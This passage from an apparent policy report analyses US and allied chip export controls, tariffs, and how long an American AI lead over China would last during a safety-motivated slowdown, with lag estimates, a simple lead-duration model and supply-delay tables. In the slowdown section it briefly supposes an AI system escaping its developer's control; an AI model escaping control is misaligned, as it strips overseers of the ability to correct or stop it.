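Washington could better reply that a chipmaking machine adds more computing power than chips bought for the same money. Suppose an immersion DUV machine exposes 200 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year. At 90 exposures per finished wafer, it could process about 15,500 wafers a year. If each wafer yields 50 working processors and each Ascend 950 uses two, that is enough for about 390,000 AI chips, equivalent to about 195,000 H100s. If the machine costs $70 million and the factory spends four times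 as much on other equipment, the total is $350 million, which would buy only 14,000 H200s. This estimate assumes that Huawei could get the memory, which it can't at present, and ignores the cost of the building. But the machines would keep producing for years, so it makes sense to treat them more strictly than chips.

It is still unclear who would bear the cost. The AI Overwatch Act would address part of the Dutch complaint, but its ban could end after 18 months, and H200 sales would remain possible under licence. The Senate's MATCH Act has no expiry date, so the Dutch government could reasonably ask for the two restrictions to last equally long.

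### Tariffs on allies

While asking for help with China, the US raised tariffs on all four supplier states. Trump announced high rates in April 2025 and lowered them in return for promises of investment.

| Supplier state | Tariff announced, April 2025 | Tariff after a deal | Investment promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, through the EU | 20% | 15% | $600 billion |
| Japan | 24% | 15% | $550 billion |
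| South Korea | 25% | 15% | $350 billion |
| Taiwan | 32% | 15% | $250 billion |

The deals didn't bring certainty. In January 2026 Trump threatened the Netherlands and seven other European countries with an extra 10% tariff for opposing his attempt to acquire Greenland, then dropped the threat within days. In February the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority to impose the country tariffs, and he replaced them with a temporary tariff under a different law.

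No supplier state seems to have answered the tariffs by loosening a chip control. These states may have wanted the controls for their own reasons, or feared that linking the two issues would bring higher tariffs. The US also used tariff talks to get more cooperation. In the joint statement accompanying its 2025 tariff deal, the EU said it planned to adopt American-style security requirements to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

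The harm is more likely to appear in the next negotiation. A Dutch minister who refuses new Chinese orders for ASML has to believe an American promise, for instance that the EU will keep getting advanced chips. After Greenland, that promise is less credible. The Netherlands and China are also still talking. Ma reports that on 25 November their foreign ministers reaffirmed the importance of a bilateral dialogue on export controls. Sjoerdsma criticised the US in parliament the next day. The dialogue gives the Dutch government a channel to Beijing that it could use if relations with Washington get worse, though it isn't a concession.

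### How a slowdown could change the suppliers' motives

No government has yet slowed its AI developers to use a lead for safety work, so the effect of such a slowdown on the supplier states can only be inferred. Two opposing effects seem plausible.

A slowdown that reduced orders would give ASML a stronger commercial reason to sell to China. Today ASML can refuse a Chinese customer and sell the machine to somebody else, because demand exceeds supply. If a slowdown left it with spare capacity, each refusal would cost it the whole profit on the machine. With sales of €40 billion, of which €8 billion come from China, China's share would rise from 20% to a third if orders from elsewhere halved, even with no increase in Chinese sales. ASML would lobby harder for export licences, and so would the towns and suppliers that depend on it. Toolmakers similarly turned to their Chinese orders in 2023,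 when other customers cut spending.

How far orders fell would depend on the kind of slowdown. Suppose American companies cut research and training from half of their compute to 20%, as Kokotajlo suggests, and use the rest to serve customers. Their capacity for customers would immediately rise by 60%. If customer demand doubled every seven months, as the world's AI computing capacity has been doing, it would fill the extra capacity in just under five months. Toolmakers might see little effect because they have long order books.

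A complete halt to training new frontier models could do much more damage. ABC News reports that five big technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that the International Energy Agency expected 75% more in 2026. That would be about $700 billion. Investors are funding this partly because they expect much better models. If a halt ended that expectation, the companies might cancel orders at TSMC and SK Hynix, which would then cancel orders for chipmaking machines.

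The US could offset some of this by guaranteeing orders for allied toolmakers or compensating them directly. The $9 billion of ASML sales that IO+ considers at risk is little more than 1% of that $700 billion. However, Congress might object to paying a Dutch company for machines it didn't sell.

The other effect is political. If something frightened the US government enough to slow down, such as an AI system that escaped its developer's control, it might frighten allied governments too. They would then have their own reason to keep China from catching up, and would care less about China's threats and ASML's lost profits. But even frightened allies wouldn't necessarily support an American plan. The Dutch government might prefer inspections and a deal with China, and might want to offer ASML's machines to get that deal. It might also suspect the US of exaggerating the danger to protect American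 companies, and the H200 sales would encourage that suspicion.

An ordinary downturn in the chip industry would be an early test of the commercial effect. If orders outside China fell and the Dutch and Japanese governments then approved more licences for sales to Chinese factories, an AI slowdown that reduced orders would probably weaken the controls too. If approvals stayed flat, the controls are stronger than the companies' interests suggest. Outsiders would have to infer the approvals from toolmakers' sales by country and the types of machine they shipped.

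Allied governments that acted out of fear of AI would leave different evidence. Speeches about AI risk are easy to make, so they would prove little. It would be stronger evidence if Japan restricted DUV coaters, or the Netherlands ended repairs at SMIC, without an American deadline and cited loss of control over AI as the reason. Restrictions on their own AI developers would be stronger still, since those would do nothing to please Washington's China hawks. A government acting out of fear would also tighten its rules soon after an AI incident, even if its companies were losing orders.

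## How long a lead lasts when the United States slows and a supplier defects

If a supplier state defects during an American slowdown and resumes sales that the common controls ban, China catches up sooner. How much sooner depends on the size of the lead, each country's rate of progress, and the time Chinese companies need to turn the deliveries into working AI chips.

### Estimates of the American lead

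Researchers usually measure the lead by looking back. They find the American model that was about as capable as the best Chinese model is now, and count the months between the two releases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, does this by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

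chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI (2026) fitted a formula to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, in which a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals a task's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the same scale, the newer GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

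DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of only two months. The difference between that figure and CAISI's estimate comes mostly from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, so CAISI's estimate is probably better.

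In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also combines many tests. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Moonshot then released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and some observers concluded that the American lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models at designing web pages. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as writing that China had caught up.

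The most careful reply, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), calculated the gap on two indexes. K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, which are K3's strengths. On hard mathematics, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

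Other estimates fall in between. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks K3 does better on tests than in practical use. The AI newsletter Interconnects estimates that the gap, once six to nine months, is now three to five. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the UK's AI Security Institute puts open models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind. That gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025.

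| Estimate | Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | 7 on average (4–14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 | About 6, at least 4 |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3 | 3–5 |

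Some widely quoted figures measure the gap between US and Chinese models in scores instead of time. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7% in April. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* puts it at 6% in July, citing Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3% in October. These figures are of little use for planning a slowdown, because two models can score within a few points of each other on an easy test and be many months apart on a hard one.

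A month of lead is also worth more when progress is faster. Epoch AI found in May that open models were four months behind the best closed ones, or eight points on its index. At the average pace of 14 points a year that it has measured since September 2024, eight points would take nearly seven months. For a slowdown, the gap that matters is the one measured at the average pace, rather than in calendar months.

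A government planning a slowdown would also want to know how long China needs to reach the current American level. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest American model of the spring, in March 2027, just under eight months after K3's release. The projection's 90% range runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027.

Public releases only partly show how good either side's best models are. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview in February, six weeks before the company announced it. In July, scaling01 thought that American companies had probably finished training stronger models, including GPT-6, and that their release would make the gap obvious. GPT-6 has since come out and the next Chinese flagship models are late, so the lead has probably grown since the summer.

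### Compute on each side

According to the April 2026 estimate described earlier, China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than an eighth of the world's total. Even if American companies owned all the rest, they would have had less than seven times as many as China.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in compute at tenfold. Rented chips may explain the difference, since the advantage could be nearly twelvefold if the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad were counted as American.

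New chips matter more than old ones because the total grows so quickly. Astral Codex Ten cites Institute for Progress forecasts that, without smuggling, the US would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. With smuggling at its usual rate, the US would add ten times as much, and if it also sold China advanced chips freely, only about twice as much. Anthropic cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China if it tightened its controls.

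A tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years, according to Astral Codex Ten. The measured lead is about half that or less, partly because several competing companies divide American compute among themselves and use much of it to serve customers.

### A simple model

Suppose the US has a lead of L months. It slows to a speed s and China moves at a speed r, where 1 is the normal pace. Each month the US makes s months of progress and China makes r months, so the lead shrinks by r − s. While r is greater than s, the lead lasts:

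T = L ÷ (r − s)

If the United States leads by eight months and slows to 0.5 times its normal speed, the slower end of Kokotajlo's guess about his rule on compute, China at its normal speed closes the gap in 8 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 16 months. If export controls hold China to 0.7, closing the gap takes 8 ÷ (0.7 − 0.5) = 40 months. If a supplier state then defects and Chinese speed rises to 0.9, it takes 8 ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 20 months. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured what any particular control does to Chinese speed.

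| American speed | China at 1 | China at 0.9 | China at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a complete halt) | 8 months | 9 months | 11 months |
| 0.5 | 16 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 0.75 | 32 months | 53 months | The lead grows |

Allied cooperation prolongs the US lead much more in a mild slowdown than in a complete halt. If the US stops completely, cutting China's speed from 1 to 0.7 adds only about three months. If the US goes at half speed, the same cut adds two years. In a mild slowdown the two countries move at similar speeds, so a small change in China's speed greatly changes how quickly the gap closes.

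The times are also proportional to the lead. If the lead is five months, as scaling01's estimate for K3 suggests, those in the middle row fall to 10, 12.5 and 25 months. A cautious government would end the slowdown before the lead reached zero. If it wanted to keep three months of an eight-month lead, the same shorter times would apply.

The model assumes constant speeds, but a real slowdown would begin with chips already installed and orders already placed. It also leaves out theft. A spy who copied the best American AI model in the second month would erase most of the lead at once, regardless of what ASML was selling.

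The 40-month estimate also leaves out AI-driven acceleration. If AI systems doubled the speed of research in both countries, the lead would last only 20 months. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which could fall in the middle of a slowdown that started in 2027.

### What sets China's speed

Chinese developers need compute for training and experiments. They also use published American ideas, do research of their own, and distil American models.

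In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on answers or task demonstrations from a strong "teacher" model. They pay for each difficult answer once and can then reuse it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen.

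A student model doesn't acquire all of its teacher's abilities, and training it still takes advanced chips. Anthropic argues that tighter limits on compute would therefore also reduce distillation. If so, supplier states that refuse to sell to China slow its copying of models as well as its research.

Sources with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation matters, and each has a reason to exaggerate. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason China is catching up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. 陳 (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, reports that Anthropic has counted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it suspects were distillation, and has named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot says K3 performs well because of the company's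 own design improvements.

Recent delays are better evidence. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Zhipu missed the date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new American rule on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027.

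Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Moonshot's K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which cites The Information. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has also delayed its next model.

Moonshot forecast that its releases would come half as often without foreign compute, which would mean a speed of 0.5 if each new model still improved on the last by the same amount. That is probably too low for China as a whole, because a model that takes twice as long to develop may improve by more, and Moonshot relies on rented chips more than most. Moonshot is also adapting. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company switched to distilling from other models after OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access, and 陳 reports that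 it is renting more chips in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese ones.

Still, a Chinese speed of 0.7 no longer looks far-fetched. The four supplier states did little to bring this about, because the blocks on distillation came from American companies and the rule on rented chips from the US Commerce Department.

### Whether slowing the US slows China

Kokotajlo's claim that China would slow down if the US did can go into the same model. Let c be the share of Chinese progress that depends on current American progress. China's speed is then:

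r = 1 − c × (1 − s)

At an American speed of 0.5, China would slow to 0.7 without export controls only if 60% of its progress came from American work (c = 0.6). If c were 0.25, China would slow to about 0.88, and an eight-month lead would last 21 months instead of 16. Nobody knows the value of c, so China's reliance on copying could extend the lead by a few months or by two years.

GLM-5.5's delay suggests c is well above zero, since Zhipu fell behind when it lost access to American outputs. Chinese scores also rose faster than American ones from about autumn 2025, according to scaling01, even though American developers had more compute and better models to help them. Copying would explain that, but so would Chinese companies focusing on the tests the public watches.

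The formula is more favorable to Kokotajlo's argument than reality would be, because it assumes that China slows down at once. In fact, Chinese developers would still have months of existing American work to copy.

### From a defection to usable compute

A defection would have to supply China with very roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents to raise its speed from 0.7 to 0.9. This estimate relies on the AI Futures Project's best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, a speed of 0.7 corresponds to 63% of the compute China would otherwise have, and 0.9 to 87%. The 1.1 million is the difference between those shares of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress estimates China will have by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project's guess is about research that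 AI systems do themselves, so the result is only a rough guide to present conditions.

The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would supply more than half of that. About five million stacks of high-bandwidth memory would let Huawei produce a similar share, assuming each Ascend 950 uses four stacks and two Ascends match one H100. The full amount would take nearly nine million stacks, two-thirds of what China bought before the American ban. Six more immersion DUV machines could print enough processors in a year, but Huawei would have no source for the memory.

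The delays in the table are rough estimates for a defection on the first day of the slowdown. The last column assumes that Chinese speed stays at 0.7 until the new compute is ready and then rises to 0.9. Without a defection, the lead would last 40 months.

| What the supplier sells | What China must do first | Delay in months | How long the lead lasts, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Install them, or log in to a rented data centre | 1–3 | 21–22 |
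| High-bandwidth memory | Package it with processors and build servers | 4–6 | 22–23 |
| Foundry access, old design | Wait for wafers, then package the chips | 6–9 | 23–25 |
| DUV machines | Install and tune them, then make chips | 12–18 | 26–29 |
| Foundry access, new design | Redesign the chip for a finer process | 18–24 | 29–32 |
| EUV machines | Learn a new manufacturing process | 36–60 | 38–40 |

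Memory chips are the most dangerous thing a supplier state could sell in the first year, because memory supply limits Huawei's output more than anything else does. Taiwanese processors or Dutch chipmaking machines would add much less to that output unless Huawei also got more memory.

Huawei could reorder the 7-nanometre processors that TSMC made until 2024, because the design already exists. Moving to one of TSMC's finer processes would usually take more than a year, because Huawei's engineers would have to lay out the circuits again and test the result. TSMC has little spare capacity now, but a slowdown that reduced American orders could create some.

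SMIC has used immersion DUV machines for years, so it would only need to install new ones, adjust them to match the rest of the factory, and wait a few months for the first wafers. It has never run an EUV machine. TSMC, Samsung and Intel spent many years learning to use them with ASML's help, partly because the early machines were unreliable. SMIC would start with reliable machines, but learning to use them in three years would still be fast.

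These delays give the US time to respond. If South Korea approved memory exports in March, the US would have until about July to persuade it to reverse the decision before Huawei could deliver many finished chips. If the exports were EUV machines, the US would have years. But exports that take longer to have an effect are harder to undo, because memory helps only while deliveries continue, while a chipmaking machine keeps working for as long as its owner can maintain it.

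### One year, three years and ten years

Rearranging the formula shows that the lead lasts through a slowdown if China's speed is no higher than the American speed plus the ratio of the lead to the slowdown's length. With an eight-month lead and an American speed of 0.5, the United States can slow down for a year and still be two months ahead, even if China stays at full speed. With a five-month lead, the lead lasts the year only if China is slowed to about 0.92.

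For a slowdown of that length, the governments that matter most are those that can supply compute quickly: the US, South Korea, Taiwan, and countries such as Malaysia with data centres that Chinese companies rent. New Dutch or Japanese chipmaking machines would arrive too late to make much difference. The Netherlands has already made its main contribution by keeping EUV machines out of China.

A three-year slowdown requires holding China to about 0.72, or 0.64 if the lead is five months. Three years is long enough for new DUV machines to produce chips and for old ones to deteriorate under a ban on repairs, so the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to refuse both machines and servicing from the beginning. A defection in the last few months would do little harm.

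For the lead to last ten years, China could go no faster than 0.57, barely above the American speed. Export controls are far too imprecise to hold China to that speed for a decade. All four supplier states would have to keep withholding everything from memory to EUV, and the companies that make parts for Chinese toolmakers would have to withhold those too. Even then, China might develop its own machines. Astral Codex Ten expects China's domestic chipmaking to take a decade or more to pay off, which is about as long as the slowdown would last.

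A ten-year slowdown therefore requires China to slow down as well, under an agreement like Plan A. The supplier states would then mainly help count chips, and a Dutch government that disliked the MATCH Act might find that role easier to accept.

The time safety research needs is as uncertain as the length of the lead. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that aligning superintelligence would probably take more than a year, and that a decade might not be enough if only humans did the research. If he is right, the slowdown easiest to arrange without the Dutch and Japanese governments is too short.

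### Measurements that would narrow the range

CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute could reduce the uncertainty about the lead by running the same private tests on every leading American and Chinese model as soon as it came out. American companies could also tell CAISI when they finished training each model. For Chinese models, the US would have to rely on intelligence or the companies' own statements.

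China's speed will be easier to estimate in 2027. According to scaling01's July figures, the scores of Moonshot's models on Epoch AI's index were rising by 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the average American pace. If the best Chinese score rises by about ten points during 2027, China's speed is roughly 0.7 of that pace. If it rises by 14, the American rule on rented chips and the blocks on distillation have made little difference. Moonshot would normally release its next major model in January, so a delay until the middle of the year would be an early sign of a slower pace.

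Researchers would find it harder to measure how much Chinese progress depends on American progress. They could compare Chinese developers that lost access to American models with those that kept it, provided both had similar compute. A pause of six months or more in American releases would be a better test. If Chinese progress continued at its old pace well after Chinese developers had copied the last American models, slowing the US would do little to slow China.

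Outsiders could use the stored H200s to measure how quickly foreign deliveries become usable compute. If Beijing let the chips in, cloud companies would soon advertise the new capacity, and outsiders could count the weeks between the two events. To measure the delay for memory, a laboratory could take apart new Huawei chips and compare the production dates on the foreign memory with the date the chips went on sale.
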